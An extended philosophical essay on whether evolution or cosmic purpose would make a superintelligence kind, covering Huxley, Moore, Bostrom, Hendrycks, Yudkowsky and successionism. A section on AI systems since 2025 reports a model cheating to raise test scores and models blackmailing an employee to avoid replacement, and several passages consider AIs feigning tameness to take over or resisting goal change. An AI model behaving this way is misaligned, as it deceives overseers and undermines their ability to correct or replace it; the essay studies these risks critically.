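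T. H. Huxley concluded that moral progress depends on fighting what he called the cosmic process. He argued that the struggle for existence rewards those who push their rivals aside, whereas morality requires people to restrain themselves and help as many others as possible to survive. He later compared society to a walled garden. The gardener pulls up the plants that had won the struggle for that soil and grows others that would have lost it, and the weeds return if he stops working. Teilhard would have expected the universe to help the gardener's work, but Huxley expected human nature's older instincts to work against moral progress for as long as the world lasts.

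Ten years later the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore made a more exact criticism in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of his book *Principia Ethica*. He aimed it at Herbert Spencer, who thought that conduct becomes more ethical as it evolves, because people who live close together gradually give up fighting and learn to cooperate. Moore observed that Spencer argues at length that some conduct is more evolved, then claims to have shown that it is better, without arguing for the step from one to the other.

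Spencer also offered an argument for this step. If life contains more pleasure than pain, and more evolved conduct produces more life, then more evolved conduct might seem to produce more pleasure. Moore replied that a small quantity of intensely happy life could contain more pleasure than a large quantity of life that is barely worth living. For example, 100 people with 10 units of pleasure each have 1,000 units in total, while 900 people with 1 unit each have only 900. For the same reason, a galaxy with more minds than ours is not necessarily better.

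Moore accepted that what evolved later might be better on the whole. But people can find that out only by comparing the results and judging them, and they couldn't infer from it which future results will be improvements. Moore also allowed that knowledge of evolution might help people work out what they can achieve and how, which would be useful to someone who already knows which outcomes are good.

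He added that the rise from microbes to humans happened because conditions on Earth suited it, and that progress is not a law of nature. Natural selection is a law, since the same conditions always lead to the same results, but under other conditions it would produce decline or the extinction of humanity. So even someone who thinks evolution has brought enormous progress needs a separate reason to expect a machine to bring more.

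### The naturalists' reply

Moral naturalists, who think that morality is part of the natural world, have a good answer to some of this. Moore's most famous argument was that whatever natural thing someone identifies with goodness, such as pleasure, people can still sensibly ask whether that thing is good, so the two must be different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) explains how later philosophers answered him. Water is H₂O, but people could still sensibly ask whether it was, because nobody could have discovered this by thinking about the meaning of the word "water". Goodness might likewise be a natural property that people have to discover by investigation. According to the encyclopedia, moral naturalism may now be the most popular view of what morality is.

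This reply successfully defends naturalism but not Spencer's argument. Even if goodness is a natural property, someone has to find out which one it is and then check whether evolution increases it. A naturalist who identified goodness with the happiness of conscious creatures, for example, would have to measure that happiness, because counting the world's neurons or transistors would not show whether it had increased.

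The American philosopher John Dewey offered a bolder defence in 1898, in an essay also called *Evolution and Ethics*. He thought T. H. Huxley had exaggerated the conflict. A gardener uses one part of nature, such as water and sunlight, to change another, so he is not fighting nature as a whole. Huxley had conceded something similar when he wrote that morality is, strictly speaking, part of the cosmic process, just as the governor that limits an engine's speed is part of the engine.

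Dewey then extended T. H. Huxley's point that fitness depends on conditions. Humans live among laws, customs and neighbours, he argued, so the fittest humans are those who suit that society. He imagined the leader of an early tribe who refuses to kill the sick and the old. Caring for them uses up food, but it teaches the tribe foresight and loyalty, and rivals without those habits cannot withstand such a tribe. Dewey concluded that, for people in society, the fittest are the best and the unfit are more or less the antisocial.

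This is the strongest naturalist support for the value premise, because it explains how evolution could come to favour kindness after hundreds of millions of years of favouring predation. But a society can also reward bad conduct. In a police state, informers prosper while honest people go to prison, and being fitter does not make the informers morally better. Dewey could reply that fitness includes being ready for change, and that a cruel society may not last. But slavery lasted for thousands of years, and many people who adapted to it did very well.

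Dewey's own account of life raises a further problem for expecting a superintelligence to be kind. He stressed that living things alter their surroundings to suit their needs, and that humans do this far more than other animals. A superintelligence could do it even more. If kindness is fit only because people live among others who reward it, a machine that no longer needed those others could change the conditions that made kindness fit.

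Oliver Curry (2006), in *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?*, follows Hume in arguing that values come from desires, and that moral values are the goals of drives that evolved to make animals cooperate. Such drives lead animals to care for relatives, trade favours, punish cheats and settle disputes peacefully. They also supply the premise that Spencer left out, a desire that allows facts to lead to an "ought". If someone wants to reach Grand Central Station and the Number 4 train goes there, she ought to take that train. If she wants to punish cheats and Derek has cheated, she ought to punish Derek.

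Curry's theory survives Moore's objections because it doesn't require evolution to have a direction. He accepts that it has none, and that a direction would not be good just because evolution followed it. On his account, people care about fairness because they descend from a particular line of social primates. A machine has no such ancestors, though it might pick up something similar from human writing, or its makers might train it to care. The theory that best explains human kindness therefore gives no reason to expect the same kindness from every intelligent being.

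### Cooperation between unequal players

A defender of the value premise could stop deriving goodness from evolution and argue that cooperation is advantageous, so selection will fill the future with cooperative minds. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide simultaneously in each round whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the first player's payoff.

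| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| First player defects | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, a player always gets more by defecting, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. But if both players reason this way, each gets 1 when they could have had 3.

Repetition can change this. Let w be the probability of another round. The traders in the section on Tipler's ethics never trusted a cheat again, and with them honesty paid once w reached 1/2. A more forgiving strategy, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. Forgiveness gives a cheat a new opportunity. He can defect, accept a payoff of 0 in the next round while he cooperates and tit for tat punishes him, and then defect again once it has forgiven him. He gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 5/(1 − w²) in total.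 Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − w), so it does at least as well when

3/(1 − w) ≥ 5/(1 − w²), which means 3(1 + w) ≥ 5, or w ≥ 2/3.

When w is 2/3, the game lasts three rounds on average. Robert Axelrod proved that at this value or higher, no strategy does better against tit for tat than cooperating with it.

Tipler's resurrected dead would get no protection from this, because they could not retaliate. To see how much power a player needs, suppose one player is much stronger, and let q be the share of the usual punishment that the weaker one can inflict. If q = 1, the weaker player can cut a cheat's payoff from 5 to 1, as before. If q = 0, the cheat goes on getting 5. In general he gets 5 − 4q in every round after the first. Even if the weaker player never forgives him, the stronger one does at least as well by cooperating only when

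3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + (5 − 4q) × w/(1 − w), which means q × w ≥ 1/2.

If q is 0.8, w has to be at least 0.625. If q is below 1/2, no value of w is high enough, because a probability cannot exceed 1. So even the prospect of meeting forever does not protect a player who can inflict less than half of the usual punishment. When the weaker player has no power at all and w is 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average. Exploitation then raises the stronger player's expected total from 30 to 50 and lowers the weaker player's from 30 to 0, compared with cooperation.

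The weak can sometimes punish the powerful without force. A worker can hurt her employer by resigning, and people could withhold labour, factories or electricity from a superintelligence for as long as it needed them. That bargaining power would shrink as machines learned to provide these things for themselves. Powerful third parties could also protect the weak. Many countries punish cruelty to dogs, for example, because enough people care about them. But this requires someone powerful who already cares about the victims, and the game does not explain how a machine would come to care. Human concern for the weak probably owes a lot to the care that mammals give their young.

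### Bostrom's uninhabited future

Competition might also eliminate the beings whose lives are worth living. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) discusses what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution's past success is a good reason to trust it in future. He first points out that if life died out before producing observers on 99.9% of the planets where it began, the observers on the other 0.1% would still look back on an unbroken record of success. Humans would see such a record whether life's prospects were good or terrible, so Bostrom concludes that it does not support optimism. Some philosophers would disagree, because they think that a person's own existence is evidence for theories on which observers are common.

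His main argument grants that the rise of intelligence may have been nearly inevitable. He asks readers to imagine "uploads", human minds that run on computers, which outsource more and more of their mental work. An upload that can hire an arithmetic service does not need to know arithmetic. Later it hires a language service, and eventually a service that manages its personal life. Uploads that insist on doing all this themselves are less efficient, so they lose ground. The economy might end up as a wealthy network of specialised modules, far more intricate than anything in the world today, with no conscious beings in it to enjoy the wealth.

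In a second scenario, the workers remain conscious but do only drudgery. People enjoy jokes, music, friendship and games because the dispositions behind them helped our ancestors, and those dispositions might not help our successors. Bostrom points out that people already don't behave as selection would favour. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever he could, and few men do. Average incomes have risen for two centuries partly because people have fewer children than they could support. Uploads could copy themselves almost at once, and he thinks their numbers might double within days. Even if they doubled only once a month, while the economy doubled once a year, after a year 4,096 times as many minds would share twice as much wealth, so each would have about 1/2,000 of what it had before.

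Bostrom considers a good reply to his own argument, that selection sometimes favours extravagant display over efficiency. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can bear, and poetry and parties may advertise human qualities in a similar way. Future minds might keep art and play for that reason. He doubts it, because much of this display serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need. Uploads could also hire an auditor to inspect their minds directly, just as lenders today look at bank statements and ignore expensive watches. Some displays are also wasteful, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

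His other reply is that intelligent beings can make alliances, which plants and most animals cannot. If advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance and prove it, beings who still valued love and art might join the winning side in return for lasting protection. This would also help the weaker player in the game above, who could secure a promise while she still had something to offer. Such alliances require promises that a much more intelligent partner cannot break, and nobody yet knows how to make them.

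Perhaps high intelligence always brings consciousness with it. That would rule out an economy without conscious beings but make the drudgery worse, since every worker would feel it.

Survival alone would not be enough for a good outcome either. Bostrom describes a case in which beings with rich lives never die out but control an ever smaller share of the world's resources. Humans might live on in such a future as comfortably as they do now, which would make the inclusion premise true. Bostrom still considers it a disaster, because nearly all the other resources would go to minds without joy.

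Bostrom argues only that nobody has good grounds for ruling out these outcomes, not that they will happen. If competition leads that way, he thinks the only lasting remedy is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level. It might tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that enjoy their lives, whereas a single country that tried this would fall behind its rivals. The singleton could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or a benevolent superintelligence. It could also be a dictatorship, which would have no competitors to bring it down. If people need a benevolent superintelligence to control evolution, they cannot rely on evolution to produce it.

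### Selection among AIs

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks makes a similar argument about the systems that companies sell. He argues that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI can therefore be selfish without feeling greed or malice. For example, an AI that helps people build a more intelligent successor counts as selfish if the successor is harder for humans to understand.

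Selection can act on anything whose variants pass on their traits and spread at different rates. AIs meet these conditions, since companies adapt them to different jobs, copy the designs that work and abandon the others. Hendrycks imagines one company that orders its AI never to break the law, and another that orders its AI not to get caught. The two AIs usually behave alike, but when an illegal act would be profitable and unlikely to be caught, only the second can take advantage of it, so its owner grows faster and other companies copy it. Competition also leads companies to drop human checks that slow them down. Hendrycks speculates that several generations of AIs could one day pass within minutes, so selection could change them much faster than it changes animals. He thinks that if only some developers build altruistic AIs, the rest will outcompete them.

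Hendrycks contrasts this with a story in which a single responsible laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody bothers to develop a rival. Its researchers' good intentions then shape almost every AI in the world. He thinks this is highly improbable, but if it happened, his argument would not apply, because it depends on many developers competing closely.

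It also depends on weak laws. Suppose an illegal trade would earn an AI's owner $1 million, and the authorities have a 10% chance of catching it. The crime pays on average unless the fine is more than $10 million. With a larger fine, the law-abiding AI is fitter. Hendrycks would agree, since he recommends institutions that encourage cooperation and constraints on AIs. But the fine has to rise as AIs get better at hiding what they do. If the chance of catching the AI fell to one in a thousand, the fine would have to be more than $1 billion.

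Another reply is that people can select for good traits on purpose. Breeders turned wolves into sheepdogs, and T. H. Huxley took this as a sign that people might tame their own instincts too. Customers might tame AIs in the same way. Bayesian Investor points out that companies have so far had good incentives to train AIs to talk to users in ways that reduce political hostility. But such selection works best on traits that people can see, and an AI that understood its owners might pretend to be tame for years in order to take over, which a wolf cannot do. Wright's worry that users reward convenient untruths also applies here.

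Unlike breeders, developers can also retrain a whole model when they discover a dangerous trait, which makes the comparison with natural selection weaker than Hendrycks suggests. He answers that competition discourages them from retraining when it would delay a product or make it less useful. Both effects are real, and nobody has measured which is larger. His argument therefore doesn't establish that AIs will be selfish, but it is a good reason not to expect selection alone to make them benevolent.

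### The successor view

Some people accept that machines may replace humanity and still think the outcome could be good. Elon Musk wrote in 2014 that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and in 2025 that it increasingly appeared they were. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. In Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, Ginevra Davis finds awe as well as defeat in the later message. She suggests that being a bootloader is not necessarily bad, and mentions the immigrants who arrived at Ellis Island. But those immigrants chose to make the journey, and their children did not replace humanity.

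Davis also recounts that Musk told Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, that a colony on Mars would preserve humanity if disaster struck the Earth. Hassabis replied that a hostile superintelligence could follow the colonists there. If he is right, people who dislike the succession could not escape it by moving away, so it matters a great deal whether the successors would tolerate them.

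Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards, welcomes such a succession. In 2023 he wrote that people should "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no single authority decides how the world should be run, that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will then gain resources and power over time. He described this as a new stage in the history of the universe, after dust, stars and life, and suggested that people could regard AIs as their offspring and be proud of them.

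Sutton's four reasons, if correct, support a prediction about who will hold power, but they do not show that the powerful will deserve it. That claim has to rest on the comparison with offspring, and parents' pride usually depends on how their children turn out, including how the children treat them.

Effective accelerationism, an online movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon helped to found in 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, appeals to thermodynamics. Its founding notes call for following the "will of the universe", described as a physical bias towards civilisations that capture and use ever more energy, and disclaim any particular loyalty to biological life. Many people who use the label want faster technological progress for human benefit and do not hold the successor view.

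The movement draws on the physicist Jeremy England, who showed in 2013 that anything that copies itself must produce a minimum amount of entropy:

entropy produced ≥ ln(g/δ),

in units of Boltzmann's constant. Here g is the rate at which copies form, and δ is the rate at which they turn back into their ingredients. If copies form 1,000 times as fast as they revert, each act of copying produces at least 6.9 units. The formula gives the least that copying can cost. It doesn't follow that the universe favours copying, just as the fact that cars need fuel doesn't show that the universe favours driving.

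England has also suggested that, under some conditions, matter with a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself to absorb and release more of it. Even if that were true everywhere, the accelerationists, like Spencer, would not have shown that the tendency leads to something good. A forest fire, for example, releases energy much faster than the forest did. They could reasonably answer that they value intelligent civilisation rather than the release of energy itself, but then its value would not come from thermodynamics.

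Daniel Faggella, an American entrepreneur who writes about the future of AI, avoids this mistake. He defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable "that you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decide the future of life. He thinks a powerful machine would qualify only if it had certain traits, such as being conscious and able to keep developing new abilities and forms of value. Because a machine might lack these traits, he wants governments to work together to prevent a reckless race.

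Faggella's condition would exclude Bostrom's uninhabited economy, so he can keep a version of the value premise, but he does so by giving up the inclusion premise. A galaxy of joyful, inventive machines could meet his standard even if every human had died to make room for them. Moravec had already described heirs who would take little interest in our concerns, and he did not claim that they would be kind to us.

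The successor view has a serious argument behind it. Bostrom himself says it seems to make no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. If a trillion machines had lives as good as the best human ones, their happiness would surely count, and it could far exceed that of eight billion people. But it does not follow that killing those people would be justified, just as a government could not excuse destroying a village by founding a larger and happier one elsewhere.

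Even someone who judges a future only by its total happiness should prefer one with room for both humans and machines. The Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine civilisation that used the rest could leave the planet to humans and lose almost nothing. Supporters of succession therefore need to explain why humans must be replaced. They usually answer that succession is inevitable, but inevitability would not make it good.

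### Capability and restraint in AI systems since 2025

AI systems provide some direct evidence about whether greater ability brings greater restraint. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. A month earlier METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had reported that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes cheated to raise its score, doing so in about 30% of its attempts on one set of research tasks. When METR's researchers asked o3 ten times whether such cheating matched the user's intentions, its answer was no every time, so it could evidently identify what people wanted without always doing it.

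In the same month, Anthropic tested sixteen models from several developers in staged scenarios at fictional companies. When one scenario threatened a model with replacement, most of the models tested blackmailed an employee in at least some trials, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of its trials. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect themselves, so the figure does not measure how often such a model would behave badly in ordinary work.

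Training can greatly change how an AI behaves. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a new training method had cut o3's rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement. Ordinary conversation may be giving people a better impression of AI. In July 2026, Bayesian Investor wrote that AI was gaining a reputation as a source of information that does not side with any political tribe.

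All this is weak evidence about superintelligence. The bad results may reflect training that rewarded high scores too crudely, and developers may learn to correct this flaw. The good results come from systems whose makers can still retrain them or switch them off. In the game above, those makers would have plenty of power to punish, and a player who cooperates under that threat might behave very differently without it.

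## Why AI risk researchers gave up the appeal to cosmic purpose

In 2000 Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligence would probably be good without anyone having to make it so. That September he put aside a longer paper on programming an AI to write what he called a "small subpaper" on making one friendly. It took him eight months. Yudkowsky (2001), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, told the extropians' mailing list that the draft was more than twice as long as the rest of the original paper. By the time he published the finished version on 15 June 2001, he had abandoned the belief behind his earlier hopes.

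### Kindness as something to build

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, asks how to build an AI that helps people without harming them, and that keeps doing so as it becomes far more intelligent than its makers. His change of mind is clearest in the glossary. He defines objective morality as a set of purely factual statements that would convince any general intelligence, even one that wanted nothing, to pursue a particular goal, and he calls it "Probably nonexistent". He thinks he can prove this, but the same proof would rule out a first cause of the universe, so he leaves a little room for doubt. He also tells readers of his past works that Friendly AI does not depend on objective morality.

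Without objective morality in this sense, the superintelligence he had hoped for in 1999 could learn every fact and still have no reason to help anyone.

Yudkowsky also drew on evolutionary biology. He argued that complex functional adaptations won't appear in a program by themselves. These are traits, such as the eye, whose many parts evolved together because of what they do. He used this argument mainly to calm people who feared that an AI would become selfish or rebel against its makers, since those motives come from a long history of selection that an AI has not been through. But a parent's love is a complex adaptation too, so by the same argument an AI won't be kind unless someone designs it to be.

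He wanted an AI that could learn, and would want to learn, what people mean by friendliness, rather than one that followed a list of rules. It could then correct its programmers' mistakes, including prejudices they didn't know they had. To explain why such an AI would not rewrite its own goals for the worse, he gave the example of Gandhi, who could have become evil but didn't want to, because he cared about the people he would have hurt.

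Yudkowsky was still very hopeful. He thought programmers should aim to win "cleanly, easily, and with plenty of safety margin", and he described the AI as "a messenger to send on ahead to find humanity's destiny". His confidence now depended on the design of the machine. The weakness is that an AI corrects only what it recognizes as a flaw, and an AI that has misunderstood what people want may not recognize the misunderstanding as a flaw. Yudkowsky accepted that "you've already lost" if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly.

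### Evolution without foresight or kindness

Yudkowsky returned to evolution in November 2007 with the essay *An Alien God*. He points out that foxes seem well designed to catch rabbits, and rabbits to escape foxes, but nobody designing a toaster would give it one part to let electricity in and another to keep it out. He explains that each breeding population has its own evolution, in which the genes that make more copies of themselves become more common, and that no single evolution directs the whole of nature.

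His most memorable example is the old elephant, which starves when its last set of teeth falls out. A gene that gave such elephants a quick, painless death wouldn't harm the species, but it wouldn't spread either, because they have finished breeding. Tipler expected the last minds to be kind because kindness would take almost none of their resources. The elephant example is a reason to doubt that argument, since natural selection doesn't produce even kindness that takes no resources unless it helps genes to spread.

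Evolution also has no foresight. Our ancestors were often short of calories, so genes for loving rich food became common, and people still crave it even when it makes them ill. An engineer would have made almonds and cheeseburgers taste delicious only to people who needed the fat. Yudkowsky considers evolution closer to a god than to pure disorder, because selection isn't random, and he likens it to Azathoth, the "blind idiot God" of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories.

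Yudkowsky could accept a version of the direction premise while rejecting the value premise. T. H. Huxley had made much the same point in 1893. A Christian biologist like Dobzhansky could agree with all the biology in the essay and still believe that God works through evolution. Yudkowsky does not mention Teilhard or Tipler. He is criticizing readers who use the word "evolution" but still imagine a helpful spirit.

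Yudkowsky comes closer to the argument about machines in *Evolution As Alien God*, a wiki entry he wrote with others. He says people who imagine such a spirit may wonder whether evolution "plans to carry on working through nonbiology". Evolution doesn't plan, so the inheritance premise can't be true in that form. It could still be true in the form Hendrycks proposed, where selection acts on commercial AIs, but that version is hardly reassuring.

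In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith connects this view of nature with the fear of AI. He adds another example to Yudkowsky's elephants, a mother crab eating her young. By "deep atheism" he means not only disbelief in God but also mistrust of nature, including intelligence as a part of nature. Someone with this attitude will not expect a new type of mind to be kind by default. But nature has also produced kind people, so the attitude is a better reason for caution than for predicting disaster.

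### The disaster that was "not allowed"

In *Beyond the Reach of God*, published on 4 October 2008, Yudkowsky traced his own mistake to "a disbelief in the Future's vulnerability". He had never stated this belief to himself, but part of him had kept expecting everything to turn out all right, and he recalls believing that human extinction "was not allowed". Teilhard said nearly the same thing openly when he wrote that he had higher reasons for being sure that no disaster would end humanity early.

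Yudkowsky invented a thought experiment to cure himself of this optimism. It uses the Game of Life, a mathematical system devised by John Conway, in which each square on a grid is either alive or dead and its next state depends on how many of its neighbours are alive. The game can carry out any computation, so in principle a large enough grid could contain thinking beings. A good God could interfere with any computer running such a grid and rescue anyone suffering in it, but even God could not change what the rules mathematically produce from a given starting position. Nothing in those rules prevents a tyrant from torturing innocent people and dying happy, and Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of our world.

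Yudkowsky wants readers to notice which of their beliefs make sense only in a protected world. He says people can believe in a divine plan without believing in God, and gives Karl Marx as an example. Others feel that the Second World War was bound to happen, because millions of deaths could not have depended on which sperm fertilised one egg. He also includes people who trust that the Earth's trend towards positive-sum games, in which everyone can gain, will never reverse. Their view resembles Wright's theory of history without its warnings, although the essay doesn't mention Wright.

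The essay is a good argument against certainty, but it gives no estimate of the danger. No law of physics prevents all the air in a room from gathering in one corner, but this is so unlikely that nobody needs to prepare for it. Someone could stop feeling protected and still have good evidence that things will probably go well.

Tipler could reply more boldly that each step in the grid follows only from the step before it, whereas our physics also imposes a condition at the end of time, which the extinction of all life would violate. The thought experiment can't refute this belief, but observations of the expanding universe are much better evidence against it.

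Yudkowsky ends with some hope. People can't change the laws of physics, but they could build safeguards on top of them, and a superintelligence might one day protect everyone. But humanity has to build that superintelligence without such protection.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's early writing on superintelligence already rejected the idea that intelligence brings goodness, but he later took the risk of a mistake more seriously. In 1998 he could hardly imagine why anyone would choose to build a superintelligence with park benches as its goal. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom 2003) describes how well-meaning programmers might accidentally create one whose top goal is to make paperclips. It would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

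In the same paper, Bostrom distinguishes knowing what is right from wanting to do it. He writes that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans at ethics so far as ethics is a matter of thinking, but its designers would have to give it its original motives.

Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in 2012. It is the claim that an agent could in principle combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, so moving along one line takes you no distance along the other. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He says "almost" because a very simple mind could not hold a complicated goal, and because an agent that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

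Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis seems strange partly because we have met so few kinds of mind. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had very different personalities, but their minds were nearly identical compared with the full range of possible minds.

The orthogonality thesis doesn't require Hume to be right about motivation. Even if everyone who understands a moral truth feels some desire to act on it, a machine could have stronger conflicting desires, or its makers could build an excellent planner without the kind of beliefs that create desires.

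In 2022 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that warnings about AI use "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that only finds means to fixed ends fits the orthogonality thesis, but a generally intelligent machine could also think about its ends. This is true, but the machine would need a standard to judge them by, and at first it would have only the standards its makers gave it. A machine that cared only about paperclips would judge a new goal by whether it led to more paperclips. Humans do change their values by thinking, often because two values conflict. A machine with several conflicting goals might do the same, and it is hard to predict which goals it would end up with.

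### From possible minds to actual ones

The orthogonality thesis rules out the claim that a superintelligence must be good because it is intelligent, but not the claim that bad superintelligences, although possible, will never arise or never last. Similarly, almost any string of letters could fill a page, but nearly every page in a library makes sense because authors chose the letters and publishers rejected gibberish. A believer in cosmic purpose needs to explain how design or selection would likewise prevent bad superintelligences from arising or lasting.

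Selection could achieve a lot if it had enough time. Let p be the share of superintelligences that start out good, and suppose that in each generation the good ones leave r times as many successors as the others. After n generations, the odds that a randomly chosen superintelligence is good are

p/(1 − p) × rⁿ.

If one in a hundred minds starts out good and the odds double each generation (r = 2), the odds rise from 1:99 to about 10:1 after ten generations. A believer can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis, admit that good minds are rare at first, and still expect them to outnumber the others eventually.

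But nobody has shown that r is greater than 1. If Hendrycks is right that competition favours selfish AIs, r is less than 1, and good superintelligences become rarer in every generation. Even if r is 2, humans still have to survive the early generations, when almost no superintelligences are good.

There may also be only one generation of superintelligence for selection to act on. Bostrom argued in 2012 that an agent with almost any final goal has a reason to prevent changes to that goal, because a future version with a different goal would stop pursuing the present one. It also has reasons to stay in existence, improve its own thinking and acquire resources. If the first superintelligence could stop anyone from building a rival, selection would end there. The chance of a good outcome would then be p, the chance that the first superintelligence is kind, even if selection over many generations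 would have favored kindness.

Bostrom expects advanced minds to become alike mainly in the means they use. For example, two superintelligences that wanted entirely different things might both take over the Sun's energy. He suggests ways to predict what a machine will want for its own sake that don't require a theory of where the universe is going. One is to consider how competent its designers are and what they intend. Another, if the machine is a copy of a person's brain, is to consider that person's motives, which it may inherit.

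### What changed their minds

Yudkowsky had changed his view by June 2001, so his later essays and Bostrom's 2012 paper could not have caused the change. The change was also narrower than giving up cosmic purpose, because he explicitly abandoned only the hope that a superintelligence would discover morality for itself, an idea that owes more to Kant than to Teilhard. The part of his early thinking most like cosmic purpose was his feeling that extinction was not allowed, which he described only later.

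He gave a philosophical reason in 2001, when he wrote that objective morality probably doesn't exist. But that can't be the whole explanation, because his 1999 argument was supposed to work even if the chance that something truly matters was tiny. It counted the other possibility as zero, on the grounds that if nothing truly matters, nothing can be lost. By 2001 he no longer needed an objective standard to call an outcome bad. It was enough that nearly everyone on Earth would personally object to an AI that wiped out humanity. If d is how bad that outcome would be for us, and a superintelligence without an objective morality would bring it about, the expected gain from building one is

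p × v − (1 − p) × d,

where p is now the chance that objective morality exists and v is the benefit if it does. If v and d are equal, building the machine is worthwhile only when p is above one half. Yudkowsky did not write out this formula, but it shows why the same doubt about morality could become a reason for caution.

His other stated reason at the time was evolutionary biology. His reading list for Friendly AI began with Matt Ridley's *The Origins of Virtue*, which he recommended to dispel misconceptions about how altruism evolved. Once he had a detailed explanation of what causes human kindness, he could see that a machine would lack those causes.

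The shift from forecasting to engineering explains why he examined the matter so closely. In his example of a toll bridge, a cautious accountant assumes that half as many people as expected will pay to cross, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Likewise, a cautious forecaster may assume that an AI will have to cooperate with humans to survive, but a cautious designer has to assume that it won't. Someone who is 90% sure that the universe favours kind minds should still design for the other 10%, and once the design works without help from the universe, the belief is unnecessary.

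Yudkowsky's own recollection supports this. In another essay from the autumn of 2008, he wrote that he started his technical work on AI morality as a contingency plan in case life turned out to be meaningless, before he had admitted that his original view was wrong. He thought the important thing was that he had begun working on the problem full time instead of finding excuses not to. He was recalling events from eight years earlier and may have made them tidier than they were, but his account fits well with the long paper that began as a short one.

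The failure of recollapse cosmology is a much weaker explanation. The timing is suggestive, since astronomers discovered the accelerating expansion in 1998. Deutsch did give up Tipler's cosmology because of observations. But few early singularitarians had based their hopes on Tipler, and neither of Yudkowsky's two essays mentions a recollapse. Even if the universe were certain to collapse, a programmer could not infer from that what goals to give an AI this century.

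Embarrassment is harder to judge, because people seldom give it as a reason. Critics did make the comparison with religion. *A Superlative Schema* (2007), a post on the blog Amor Mundi, likens hopes for godlike technology to the struggles of theologians who tried to combine unlimited power, knowledge and goodness in one God. It appeared a week before *An Alien God* but six years after the change, too late to explain it. Yudkowsky also wrote freely about his Orthodox Jewish childhood, and in 2008 he compared his mistake to belief in God. He seems to have been using religion to understand his error rather than trying to hide the resemblance, though embarrassment may have influenced others in the field.

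The best-supported reasons for giving up the appeal to cosmic purpose come from philosophy, biology and engineering, and all three appear in Yudkowsky's writing from 2001. In 2008 he added a cause related to temperament, the feeling of being protected. Bostrom's papers use the philosophical argument and the idea that designers must supply a superintelligence's motives.

### What a believer can still say

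A religious believer can accept everything so far and still trust God to stop a hostile superintelligence. Yudkowsky remembers believing as a child in a God who would not fetch him lemonade from the refrigerator but would step in if things became awful enough. But history contains many horrors that God did not stop, so the believer has to explain why God would stop this one. Even a God who saved everyone's soul might let humanity on Earth die out, as Teilhard's second ending suggests.

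Bostrom (2024) proposes a more naturalistic possibility. His draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* argues that beings far more powerful than humans probably already exist. He uses "the cosmic host" to mean the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be civilisations that span galaxies, superintelligences, the makers of a simulation in which we live, or gods.

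He thinks a host probably exists, because it could exist in several ways. If the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Some theories of physics imply a multiverse, which would give such civilisations more places to arise. If we live in a simulation, somebody is running it. Humans might also add to the host by building a superintelligence.

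The members of the host might have rules for living together, much as countries have treaties. They might coordinate by meeting, or by predicting what the others would do. For example, two distant civilisations that can never exchange a signal might each care how beings in the other's region live, and be able to work out how the other reasons. Each might then treat the beings in its own region well because it expects the other to do the same only if it does. This works only if the predictions are good enough and each side's choice depends on what it predicts.

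Bostrom thinks we may have moral reasons to respect the host's rules, just as a traveller on a night train might leave the window open because the other passengers want it open. He adds that the host might know more about morality than we do, and that we may also have selfish reasons, since powerful beings could affect our future. He concludes that people should try to make any superintelligence they build a good cosmic citizen that respects the host's rules and cooperates with its members.

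This could give a superintelligence a reason to spare humans even if it cared about no one. Leaving the Earth alone would mean giving up less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light. If harming humans might lead the host to deprive it of resources worth 1% of the Sun's light, sparing them would be worthwhile if the chance of that penalty was above about one in 20 million.

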